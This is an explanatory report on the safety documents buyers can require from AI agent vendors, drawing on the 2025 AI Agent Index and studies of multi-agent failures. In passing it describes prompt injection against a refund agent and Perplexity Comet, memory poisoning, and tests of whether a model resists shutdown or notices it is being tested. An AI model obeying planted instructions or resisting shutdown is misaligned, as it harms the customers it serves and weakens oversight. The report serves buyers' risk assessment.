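# Safety documentation for AI agents: what vendors leave out and what buyers can require before signing

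## AI agents, their supply chain and the documents a buyer needs

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a series of steps and carry them out through tools, for instance by sending messages or changing records, with limited human input. Organisations are buying agents for customer service, programming and office work. Buyers can seldom look inside the product, so they depend on safety documentation, which is written evidence about the agent's failures, limits, controls, records and testing. Vendors often supply little of it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 disclosure forms that sellers of AI products had filled in for American local governments. Twenty-one contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a performance measure without giving a number for it. The forms cover many kinds of AI product, but missing results matter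 more for an agent because it takes actions itself.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A retailer that receives 2,000 refund requests a month might want to buy an agent to handle them. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, a chatbot explains the returns policy, and a member of staff still has to find the order, judge the claim and send the money. An agent also finds the order in the retailer's database, checks the date against the returns policy, calls the payment system to refund the purchase, emails the customer and closes the case.

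There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a workable test in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 products. They include a system only if it works with little oversight, breaks a high-level goal into steps, changes things in its surroundings and copes with vague instructions across related tasks. In practice, they look for at least three tool calls without human help and for write access, meaning the system can alter data as well as read it. The refund agent makes three calls in a single case (find the order, send the money, email the customer). It might still fall outside the survey, which excludes products for a single domain but includes general platforms on which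 a vendor could build such an agent.

Staufer and colleagues also point out that an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output. If the retailer's chatbot misreads the returns policy, a clerk has a chance to notice before any money moves. If the agent misreads it in one case out of a hundred, the retailer makes 20 wrong decisions a month, possibly without anyone checking them.

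The damage an agent's mistake can do depends on its action-space, which is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, and its autonomy, which is the degree to which it can choose when and how to act. IMDA treats the two separately. The retailer could buy an agent that only reads the order database and proposes refunds for a clerk to make, one that pays refunds itself but waits for approval above a set sum, or one that pays every refund and leaves a log for someone to check later. Vendors can sell all three as agents, so a buyer learns little from the name about what the product can do or when it needs approval.

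The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA mentions refunds as one use for agents. Breaking that law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

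Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, accept that the business using an agent should remain primarily responsible, but doubt that it can supervise the agent as it supervises staff. The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, which can be unexpected. An agent from an outside supplier may also take risks that its user would refuse, and its explanation of a decision may not match what produced it. A retailer can ask a clerk why she refunded the same kettle twice, but if an agent did it, the retailer has only the record that the vendor designed the product to keep.

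### The chain from model developer to buyer

Several companies are usually involved in supplying one agent. The model developer trains the AI model on which the agent runs, and the vendor sells the agent to the buyer. Sometimes one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. More often the vendor builds on another company's model. For example, HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models. IMDA's diagram of the supply chain also includes the suppliers of tools, such as the connection to a payment system.

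The labels vary from text to text, which a buyer comparing contracts should watch for. In the EU's AI Act, the "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. The vendor would ordinarily be the provider and the retailer the deployer. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle, which adapts the model for a particular use.

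Reed and colleagues describe what each party knows. The model developer knows its model's limitations and known failures but not how people will use it. The company in the middle adapts the model for the setting where harm would occur, although it is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. The user understands its own purposes best but may never hear of weaknesses found earlier in the chain. In the retailer's case, the model developer may have measured how often its model obeys instructions that a stranger hides in an email, but it has never seen the returns policy. The vendor wrote the agent's instructions and connected the payment tool, while only the retailer knows that its database files a gift under the giver's name.

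Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of risks fails to reach the user. Companies withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Some do not know that they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined. For example, the model follows the vendor's instruction to refund the person named on the order, but the database names the giver, so the woman who returned the gift gets nothing. Testing each part separately would probably have found nothing wrong.

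It is unclear how far anyone can trace such a failure to one company. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders name the component that failed or through which the harm occurred, and then its supplier. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that once a company adapts a model or builds it into a larger application, nobody can cleanly separate the result into parts and assign responsibility for each. Both positions are partly right. A payment connector that crashes has an obvious supplier, whereas the gift refund has three contributors, and even the easy case requires a record of the agent's steps.

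The division of work also limits what a vendor can repair. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which the model developer can prevent more reliably than each company that builds on the model. So the retailer needs evidence from the model developer as well as from the vendor. The developer's evidence is not enough on its own, because its system card, a report on the tests and risks of a system, may cover only the model and not the vendor's instructions and tools. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who rely on such documents risk "false assurance".

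### Four documents

A failure mode is a distinct way in which the agent can go wrong, with its cause and its effect. A failure mode list sets these out for the agent together with its tools. An entry for the refund agent might describe how the payment system sends the money but times out before confirming, so the agent tries again and the customer receives two refunds. IMDA lists broad kinds of harm, such as erroneous actions, unauthorised actions and data breaches, and a vendor could quickly copy those headings into a proposal. They are of little use to a retailer without the causes, which it needs to decide whether to entrust refunds to this agent at all and which safeguards to put around it.

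Escalation thresholds are the stated conditions at which the agent must stop and pass the decision to a person. IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and mentions limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. The retailer might want a person to see every refund above a set sum, every third claim from the same customer and every message that mentions an injury. Knowing the thresholds lets the retailer decide how much authority to give the agent and how many staff to keep. If the agent escalates one case in ten, staff handle 200 a month. If it escalates half, they handle 1,000, and the purchase may no longer pay for itself. A very cautious threshold also has a safety drawback, because people who approve requests all day tire of them and begin to trust the machine.

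An audit trail is the record of what the agent did, when, on whose authority and with what result. The audit trail specification states in advance which events the agent logs, how long the vendor keeps the log and who may read or export it. IMDA advises organisations to look for logs of tool calls and access history, and to record who delegated which permissions to the agent. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) gives an example clause for a public case-handling system, under which a person can override every AI recommendation and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The retailer can use the specification to judge whether it could reconstruct and correct a disputed refund, and so whether it could answer for the agent to a customer or a regulator.

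Third-party validation is testing or certification by a body independent of the vendor, with a stated scope. It helps the retailer decide how much of the vendor's account to accept without repeating the tests, but its usefulness depends on the scope. For example, neither SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines a service company's controls, nor ISO standards show whether a refund agent pays the right person. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often fall back on these reports or standards as a rough sign of sound practice.

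### The stages of a purchase and the buyer's bargaining power

A purchase usually begins with a request for proposals, in which the buyer describes its needs and invites offers. The retailer can require the four documents in every offer, so that it can compare vendors on the same evidence. During due diligence, the buyer checks the vendors' claims, reads the documents they sent and asks about anything missing. It then tries the agent on a limited set of cases. The retailer could use 200 old requests whose correct outcomes it knows, and let the agent propose refunds but not pay them. A trial is the buyer's only chance before signing to see the model, the vendor's tools and the buyer's own data working together.

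Contract execution means signing the contract to make it binding, not carrying out its terms. Contract management covers the time after signing, including monitoring, incidents, updates and renewal. The documents can become outdated during this stage. If the vendor replaces the model, the old failure mode list may describe a product that no longer exists. For this reason, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) says a contract should cover model updates and material changes, as well as known limitations, testing information, audit rights, incident notices and record-keeping. The paper also says that a contract can divide tasks and liability but cannot change the role that the AI Act assigns to a company based on the facts.

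The buyer's bargaining power is usually greatest before signing, when the vendor wants the sale and the buyer can still easily go elsewhere. Afterwards, the vendor owes what the contract and the law require, while the buyer has connected its systems, retrained its staff and perhaps moved people to other work. Amelia Williams of Trilateral Research noted in the Observer in 2026 that AI products improve through contact with a customer's data and workflows, which makes it harder to switch to a rival. She also observed that basic questions about data often remain unanswered when the parties sign.

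Some buyers have little power at any stage. Williams notes that a few dominant AI companies can set their terms, and change them, without negotiating. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, guidance for public buyers, explains that a buyer of a customised system can write its requirements into the contract, while a buyer of an off-the-shelf product can check where the vendor's standard terms fall short of its needs. A mid-sized retailer will often buy an off-the-shelf product, but it can still refuse to buy, or buy less. Where an outside product lacks adequate controls, IMDA suggests using another supplier, building a system in-house or choosing a narrower task, for instance one without access to sensitive data.

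Vendors do provide some information later. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed vendors and officials who saw disclosure as part of a relationship, and one official described a vendor that answered more openly, if imperfectly, because it did not fear a trap. Buyers therefore have reason to be patient with an imperfect first answer, but not to sign without one, since a vendor that is slow to answer a prospective customer has less reason to hurry once that customer has signed.

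### Public, confidential or absent

A buyer who asks for one of the four documents may find that it is public, that it exists but is confidential, or that it does not exist, and the next step is different in each case.

If the document is public, the retailer should check that it covers the current version of the agent on offer, not only the underlying model. Public documents can also lack detail. One form in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues listed 90% accuracy on "internal testing" without describing the test data, so a reader could not tell which product had been tested or on what.

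Confidentiality can be a legitimate reason to withhold a document. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that their methods were their competitive edge, and that anything they wrote to a public agency might reach a competitor through a public records request. A private retailer can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement or read the document under supervision, which a city often cannot do. It can also ask for the title, date, version and table of contents, which a vendor that has the document can supply in an afternoon.

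Sometimes a vendor can't supply a document because it never did the work or because the model developer holds the information. Vendors who built on other companies' models described to Kuehnert and colleagues an "inability—not unwillingness" to disclose what they could not see. If the model developer holds the information, the retailer can check the developer's published documents or ask the vendor to get the answer. If the work was never done, the retailer has to make the document a condition of the deal, gather the evidence itself in a longer trial, give the agent less authority, or walk away.

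Outsiders can rarely tell whether a document is confidential or doesn't exist. Staufer and colleagues worked mainly from public sources and wrote to the companies for corrections. They therefore marked a field "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. A prospective customer can learn more, because a vendor that wants the sale has a reason to reply.

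## What the developers of 30 agents publish: the 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues read the vendors' websites for 30 agents, which is where a buyer who wants to know how an agent fails will usually start. The companies describe features and prices in some detail, but the researchers could not fill 135 of their 240 entries on safety.

### How the researchers chose and described the products

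The team published the 2025 AI Agent Index in February 2026 and revised it in May. They used the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant agents, compared the results with existing lists and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. Of the 95 products they found, 30 met all their conditions.

To be included, a product had to behave like an agent in the sense described earlier and have some weight in the market. It met the market requirement if it drew at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth $1 billion or more, had signed certain safety commitments or belonged to certain industry groups. It also had to be open to the public, work without programming skills and serve general purposes. Twelve of the 30 products are chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent. Five operate a browser or a device,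 such as Perplexity Comet. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, where businesses set up agents for their own work. For these platforms, the 2025 AI Agent Index describes the most capable agent a customer could readily configure.

Seven of the authors then filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 entries in all, from material that was public on 31 December 2025. A colleague reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but they did not test the agents. The Index therefore records what companies publish, and a field counts as filled even if the safeguard a vendor describes does not work.

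Eight of the fields concern safety. The table lists them with their definitions from the paper's appendix and the number of products for which the team found information. Where the paper reports only the number of products without information, the table shows the total minus that number.

| Safety field | What it records | Products with information, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Measures against harmful actions | 21 |
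| Sandboxing | Whether the agent runs in a closed environment | 9 |
| Risks evaluated | The kinds of risk the company tested for | No count published |
| Internal safety evaluations | The company's own tests and their results | 5 |
| Third-party testing | Tests by outsiders, leaving out general compliance audits | 7, but the paper names only 3 |
| Benchmarks | The developer's scores on standard tests of capability | 9 |
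| Bug bounties | Rewards or procedures for people who report flaws | 18 |
| Known incidents | Incidents and reported vulnerabilities in 2025 | 8 |

The appendix slightly blurs the difference between "None found" (nothing public) and "None" (confirmed absence). Its instructions were to write "None found" when the researchers were confident that the information did not exist, which is a stronger claim than not having found it. Since the researchers could see only public material, a buyer is safer reading "None found" to mean that they found nothing public.

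### Where the gaps are

The team found no information for 227 entries in the Index, including 135 of the 240 on safety. So 56% of the safety entries are empty, compared with 8% of the rest. Part of the difference comes from the choice of fields, since the other fields include the product's name, its website and four that only record why the product qualified for the Index.

Enterprise platforms have the largest share of empty safety entries, at 69 of 104 (66%), followed by browser agents at 24 of 40 (60%) and chat products at 42 of 96 (44%). The retailer in the earlier example would probably get its refund agent on an enterprise platform, or from a vendor that uses one, so the 66% figure is the relevant one. The type of product may not be the cause, though. Seven of the 12 chat products, but only two of the 13 enterprise platforms, come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their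 own models and publish long reports on them. Staufer and colleagues observe that enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security.

Test results are the scarcest item. The 2025 AI Agent Index lists no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 products, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Nine products have published capability benchmark scores, compared with five that have published internal safety results. The "transparency gap" that Staufer and colleagues describe between capability and safety therefore exists but is not wide, and most vendors publish neither kind of result. Vendors that publish capability scores may be easier to press for safety results, because they have already shown that they can run a test and report a number.

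The field for known incidents differs from the others because outsiders can fill it without the vendor's help. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only product with an entry in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi had one each. Manus is also among the eight products with known incidents or reported security concerns, so its single entry is presumably a problem that somebody else reported. An empty incidents field can be good news. If the 22 products without a known incident all counted as empty there, excluding the field would leave 113 of 210 entries empty, or 54%, which is close to the share with the field included.

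Two of the four documents a buyer needs, the escalation thresholds and the audit trail specification, fall under a different heading in the Index, autonomy and control, and aren't counted in the 135. Vendors publish more under this heading, but their practices vary widely. Three programming agents ask for approval before they edit files or run commands. Four agents that browse the web ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. On six enterprise platforms, an agent can start when an email arrives or a database changes and work without human involvement until it finishes. A refund agent would ordinarily run this way, so the retailer can't assume that someone will be watching.

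Ten products show the user a detailed trace of the agent's actions, including the model's written reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. For many enterprise agents, the researchers could not tell whether customers can inspect individual runs. A detailed trace is only a start on an audit trail, which must still be available when someone later disputes an action such as a refund.

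Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. The team found none for four products that run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A retailer that noticed one agent paying the wrong people would also have to shut down the agents that book deliveries and answer complaints.

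Filled fields in the Index average 14 words. That is enough to record that an approval step exists but not the amount at which it applies, so the retailer would still have to ask for the document.

### ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity Comet

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity released Comet within eight days of each other in July 2025. Both browse the web for a user and can carry out tasks such as shopping. The 2025 AI Agent Index has a far more complete entry for ChatGPT Agent than for Comet.

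The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* file has information in every safety field except known incidents, seven of the eight. OpenAI runs the agent on a hosted virtual computer, not on the user's machine. It tested for breaches of its usage policy, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), false statements, bias, help with weapons or hacking, and autonomy. It also tested resistance to prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or email acts as an instruction to the agent. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran biological evaluations and tried to provoke dangerous answers. The user must approve certain steps, such as checking out a shopping basket.

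The AI Agent Index marks four of the eight fields for Comet, Perplexity's browser, as "None found": sandboxing, internal evaluations, third-party testing and benchmarks. Perplexity describes safeguards against prompt injection and has a scheme for reporting flaws. The Index also records incidents, which outsiders uncovered. Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that Comet could obey commands planted in a web page, and other reports described a hidden interface able to run commands on the user's computer. The researchers could not establish which model Comet uses, and they did not encounter a case in which it asked for approval.

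Staufer and colleagues place Comet at the top of their five-level scale of autonomy, where the user at most approves actions and may only observe. They point out that Perplexity nevertheless discloses very little about it. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that Comet fails more often than ChatGPT Agent. The study did not test the two side by side, and the number of known incidents depends partly on which products security researchers choose to examine.

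OpenAI's longer file would also leave many of the retailer's questions unanswered. SecureBio's work concerned biology, and the published autonomy benchmarks cover programming and research. None of this measures how often an agent pays the wrong customer. The prompt-injection tests come closest, although OpenAI used its own test data.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, describes a model in the same family as o3, one of its earlier reasoning models. By the end of the year, the Index's file listed GPT-5 models and GPT-4o as available. That list may cover ChatGPT as a whole rather than the agent, but a buyer should ask which model was tested and which one the agent uses now.

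### Why tests of the model leave out much of the agent

Most products in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a vendor with no tests of its own can answer a buyer by sending the model developer's system card. The card describes how the model behaved in the developer's test set-up. The vendor adds instructions, tools, memory and approval rules, and Staufer and colleagues argue that the behaviour that matters for safety arises from these together.

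The same system card can apply to refund agents that carry different risks, depending on what their tools allow. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden line that tells the agent to send the full price to a new bank card, an attack the system card may well cover. If the agent can only read orders and propose refunds, obeying produces a bad suggestion that a clerk may catch. If the agent can pay any card, the money is gone. If the payment tool returns money only to the card the customer used, the attack fails even when the model follows the hidden instruction.

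The failure rate, as well as the consequences, can differ from what the model developer's tests found. The vendor may have instructed the agent to settle complaints quickly, or a case may run to 15 emails where the developer's tests used one. Staufer and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test the agent with the tools and level of autonomy it will have in use, which the model developer cannot do for every customer of every vendor.

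Evidence about the model still has some value, because so many products share a few model families that a weakness in one model should concern buyers of every agent built on it. A model that often obeys planted instructions is a poor basis for an agent that reads strangers' emails. A good score is much weaker evidence that an agent is safe, since the vendor can still connect the model to a payment tool with no spending limit.

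The researchers sometimes counted evidence about a model as evidence about the agent built on it. Their rules exclude tests of a model alone unless the context makes them relevant to the agent. But for Claude Code, the best-documented product in the Index, the entries on risks, internal evaluations, outside testing and benchmarks all refer to the system card for Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. That card includes a section on the misuse of agents and a test of tool use by the outside security company Gray Swan, so it is more relevant to the product than a test of chat answers would be. Claude Code also includes permissions and a sandbox, though, and half of its perfect score rests on a report about the model. The Index's file on ChatGPT likewise uses documents about GPT-5 to describe its guardrails and the risks evaluated.

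Outside testers may not have tested the version of a model that a vendor uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's survey of AI companies, says that the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model in September 2025 and that the research group Apollo also worked on a pre-release snapshot. It helps that Anthropic compared the testers' first findings with its own results for the snapshots and the final versions. But the UK institute was studying whether the model might resist being switched off and whether it notices that it is being tested. That work may reassure a retailer somewhat without telling it anything about the refund tool.

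A company's card for one agent doesn't cover its other products. OpenAI also sells Agent Builder, which businesses can use to set up their own agents, and a refund agent would look much more like one of those than like ChatGPT Agent. The AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* file lists a guardrail module that customers can add and a closed environment for running code, but the entries for risks evaluated, internal evaluations and third-party testing are all "None found".

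### Counts that do not add up

The paper gives conflicting counts of agent-specific system cards. In their main findings, Staufer and colleagues list four, for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only two, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, repeats the figure of four. For Claude Code, the difference may come from counting the Opus 4.5 card in one place and not the other. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name among the 30 products on the AI Agent Index home page. ChatGPT Agent is the only clear case, and a buyer should check the other three before relying on them.

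The figures for outside testing also leave four products unaccounted for. The paper reports no information on it for 23 of the 30 products and names only three that have some (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). The Index's own entries mention SecureBio for ChatGPT Agent and Gray Swan for Claude Code, which suggests that three is too low. The home page says that the 23 products "have no third-party testing", which the researchers had no way to establish from a lack of information.

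The field for risks evaluated is harder to explain. It is the only one of the eight without a published count. The published figures imply 133 empty entries in the other seven fields, and the total for all eight is 135, so only two products would lack an entry for risks evaluated. The files on Agentforce and Agent Builder already account for those two. It is hard to believe that the other 28 products all have an entry when only seven of the 30 come with system cards. Perhaps some entries contain a few words that the team did not regard as documentation, so the same field was counted as filled in one place and empty in another. The figures for stop controls are also incomplete, since 20 products have them and four lack them, which leaves six unexplained.

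The researchers have posted their full data, so anyone can recount. None of these conflicts would overturn the main result. At least three-quarters of the products have no outside testing on record, whether the number that do is three or seven, and more than half of the 240 entries would still be empty even if a few were wrong. The smaller numbers are less reliable, so a buyer should check the vendor's own entry before confronting the vendor with one.

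### What a buyer can conclude from "None found"

The AI Agent Index describes some guardrails for Salesforce's Agentforce, such as checking a customer's identity before the agent takes sensitive actions. For sandboxing, risks evaluated, internal evaluations and third-party testing, its entry is "None found". Yet Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) covers Agentforce, with a reporting date of 13 October and an update on 21 November, more than a month before the researchers' cut-off. The summary confirms that Salesforce's systems underwent penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, and describes the scope, but deliberately leaves out the findings.

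Salesforce also says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a collection of companies' accounts of their own practices, that it tests its AI systems by attacking them with both human testers and software. It gives no results for Agentforce there. The researchers may have been right to leave the fields empty, since a summary without findings is weak evidence and a penetration test may cover only ordinary software flaws. But Salesforce has done some testing, and a prospective customer can ask for the report by its title and date. The customer might see the findings under a confidentiality agreement. Enterprise vendors are used to sharing documents this way, so part of their 66% may be material that exists but is not public.

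The companies had a chance to fill the gaps. On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent each of them the draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded in any way, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 products. Companies that didn't reply may still have had something to add, since the four weeks ran across the holidays and companies have less reason to answer academics than potential customers. Still, a company with a good test report could easily have mentioned it.

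The selection criteria also limit the findings, because they favour large, well-known companies and exclude single-purpose agents. The retailer might buy from a small vendor that sells only refund agents, and it is hard to guess whether that vendor would disclose more or less. It may have no staff to write reports, or it may have tested its one task more thoroughly than Salesforce could test every use of Agentforce. The researchers also read only English and Mandarin documents, so a vendor that publishes its safety material in German, for example, could appear to disclose less than it does.

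### The 2024 edition and later corrections

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), allows a rough comparison. It described 67 systems in 33 fields as of 31 December 2024, and recorded a public safety policy for 13 systems (19%), internal safety evaluations for five (7.5%) and external ones for six (9%). A year later, 15 of the 30 products (50%) referred to a safety framework and five (17%) had published internal safety results.

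Most of this apparent progress could come from the change of sample. The 2024 edition included 18 academic projects and many lesser-known systems, whereas the 2025 edition covered only prominent products. Five systems disclosed internal safety results in each edition, and the share rose because the second list was less than half as long. The questions changed too. Only nine fields stayed the same, according to the project's method page, *Further Details*. When the 2024 team found nothing, they wrote "None" or "Unknown", whereas the 2025 edition distinguishes a failed search from a confirmed absence.

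The 2024 edition doesn't help with the refund agent either. Casper and colleagues noted that many customer service agents did not meet their criteria, often because the systems were no more agentic than an ordinary chatbot of the time. Vendors may have made these products more agentic since then.

The 2025 study passed peer review and appeared at a conference in Montreal in June 2026. The May revision did not change the headline counts, which match those in an older copy of the paper on the project's website. In June the home page still showed the 2025 edition as the latest. Anyone can submit a correction through the AI Agent Index's *Get in Touch* form, but the page does not list past corrections. The Index may still show "None found" for a vendor that has published a test report since December 2025, so a buyer should search again before raising the gap with the vendor.

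## Listing the ways an agent can fail: a study of multi-agent systems

Few vendors in the AI Agent Index publish safety test results, and a vendor that has never written down how its agent fails may not know where to begin. One place to start is the agent's own records. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used records of agents at work to list 14 failure modes in systems where several agents built on large language models (LLMs) divide a task between them. A refund product sold as one agent can be such a system, with one agent reading the customer's email, a second checking the returns policy and a third making the payment.

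### How the researchers built their list

The researchers used seven open-source systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents in staff roles. HyperAgent imitates a team of programmers, AppWorld puts agents for services such as Gmail and Spotify under a supervisor, and AG2 is a general kit for building agents. The researchers kept Magentic-One and OpenManus, two general-purpose systems, for a later check. They gave each system the kind of tasks it was designed for and saved the full record of each run, called a trace. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines.

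Annotators then spent over 20 hours each reading more than 150 traces from the first five systems. They followed grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers draw their categories from the material instead of starting with a list. They labelled each failure they saw and compared the label with those already in use. Once new traces stopped producing new kinds of failure, they grouped the labels into failure modes.

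Such a list is of little use unless two people who read the same trace find the same failures in it. Three annotators therefore labelled the same five traces separately, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If *a* is the share of judgements on which two people agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The correction matters because most failures are absent from most traces, so two careless annotators who nearly always answer "absent" might agree 80% of the time. If two people agree on 90% of judgements when chance would give 80%, kappa is 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.5.

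The first round gave a kappa of only 0.24. The annotators rewrote, split, merged and deleted definitions until they agreed, then scored 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on five more. The published figure of 0.88 equals the average of those two rounds, so it seems to rest on ten traces. The team also got 0.79 on the two systems it had held back. The 0.24 may be the most useful number for a buyer, because it shows that experts with written definitions can still disagree about what went wrong. Experts will probably also disagree when they apply a vendor's first list.

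The researchers compared the answers of OpenAI's o1 model with their own on the last five traces they labelled themselves, then used it to label most of the remaining traces. It agreed with 94% of their judgements but found only 77% of the failures they had marked, so the published shares of each failure mode are approximate.

### What went wrong and how often

Cemri and colleagues sort the 14 failure modes into three categories. In their April 2025 version, 42% of the failures were specification issues, meaning faults in the system's design or instructions. Another 37% arose between agents, and 21% came from poor checking of the result or from stopping too early. The most common mode was repeating a completed step, at 17%, followed by an agent acting against its own stated reasoning (14%) and proceeding on a wrong assumption without asking for clarification (12%).

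In one trace, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the app's instructions that the username was a phone number, but did not say so. The supervisor did not ask, and they repeated the failed login until the task failed. The same thing could happen in a refund product if the policy agent reads that sale items have a shorter return period but tells the payment agent only that the customer has 30 days.

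These percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't mean that an agent repeats a step in 17% of cases. They also don't measure harm, so a repeated database search that wastes a second counts the same as a repeated payment that costs the retailer the price of a kettle.

The paper separately reports how often the systems failed at their tasks. On GPT-4o and Claude-3 models, the failure rate ran from 41% for AG2 on olympiad problems to 86.7% for AppWorld. Each system was tested on its own benchmark, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The paper also gives ChatDev's rate as 66.7% in one place and 75% in another. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so a buyer should not quote these rates to a vendor in 2026.

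The argument about causes has aged better. Cemri and colleagues believe better models alone will not remove these failures, because many come from how the designers arranged the agents. ChatDev already had agents that checked its work, but they often checked only whether the code compiled, and they approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves. When the researchers added a check against the purpose of the task, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points with the same model. This shows that design matters, but not how much a better model would have helped. A retailer should still be wary of a vendor whose only answer to a known failure is that the next model will fix it.

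### What researchers added in 2026

The team had more than 1,600 labelled traces by the time it presented *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. In *AgentRx* (2026), researchers ran their own diagnostic tool on 1,022 of those traces, and 7.6% received a label that matched none of the 14 failure modes. *MAADBench* (2026) adds two families of failure, one for an agent that lacks the ability to do its part and one for errors that spread from an earlier step.

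In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) found a much larger gap. They collected 1,196 failures from public discussions and code changes on GitHub and 397 from research papers, and sorted them into 65 types. About 63% of the GitHub failures fell into types that Cemri's list lacks. The researchers also inspected 50 of the failures individually and judged that 39 would not fit Cemri's list. Much of the difference comes from the sources, since the GitHub reports were mostly about tools, connections and infrastructure, whereas research papers focus on planning and reasoning. Neither source can show how common a failure is, because people report what they notice. Cemri's list is still more detailed on failures between agents.

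Li and colleagues also record who or what was responsible for each failure, which a buyer will want to know because failures that look the same can need different fixes. If a retailer's refund never arrives because the agent kept retrying a failed call and ignored the error message, the vendor can add a limit on retries. If the agent's request was correct but the payment company had changed its interface, the vendor needs to watch for such changes.

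*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that work for different owners. The Salesforce-led team recorded more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and listed 20 failure modes. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The retailer may soon receive refund requests from customers' own agents, and it should assume that the refund agent will accept the claims in them unless the vendor adds a check. The researchers built the scenarios to expose failures, so the study does not estimate how often this would cause harm.

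A retailer whose product is a single agent can put less weight on failures between agents. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied Cemri's 14 failure modes to failed runs on several benchmarks and found failures between agents less prominent on τ²-bench, which covers customer service tasks.

### Microsoft's list, which starts from attacks

Cemri and colleagues deliberately left out security, cost and efficiency, so their list has no category for attacks such as a customer hiding an instruction in an email. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, approached agent failures from the security side. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued what it had found in its own attacks, asked other groups in the company to vet the list, and interviewed outside developers.

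Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* describes its method as a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts examine how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. Because the analysis covered future systems as well as current ones, it could include failures that had not yet happened. The list separates security failures, such as an outsider changing what the agent is trying to do, from safety failures, such as an agent giving some users worse service without being told to. It also separates failures unique to agents from older ones, such as false statements, that matter more when the AI can act.

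Each list would help the retailer find refund problems that the other could miss. Microsoft's includes memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and later acts on. It would also prompt the retailer to check whether the agent treats some customers worse than others. Cemri's study counts a run as a failure only when the system misses its objective, so it would not count a refund that arrives late for one group of customers. But an attacking team has less reason to look for an agent that pays twice because it lost track of what it had done, a kind of failure that is common in Cemri's traces.

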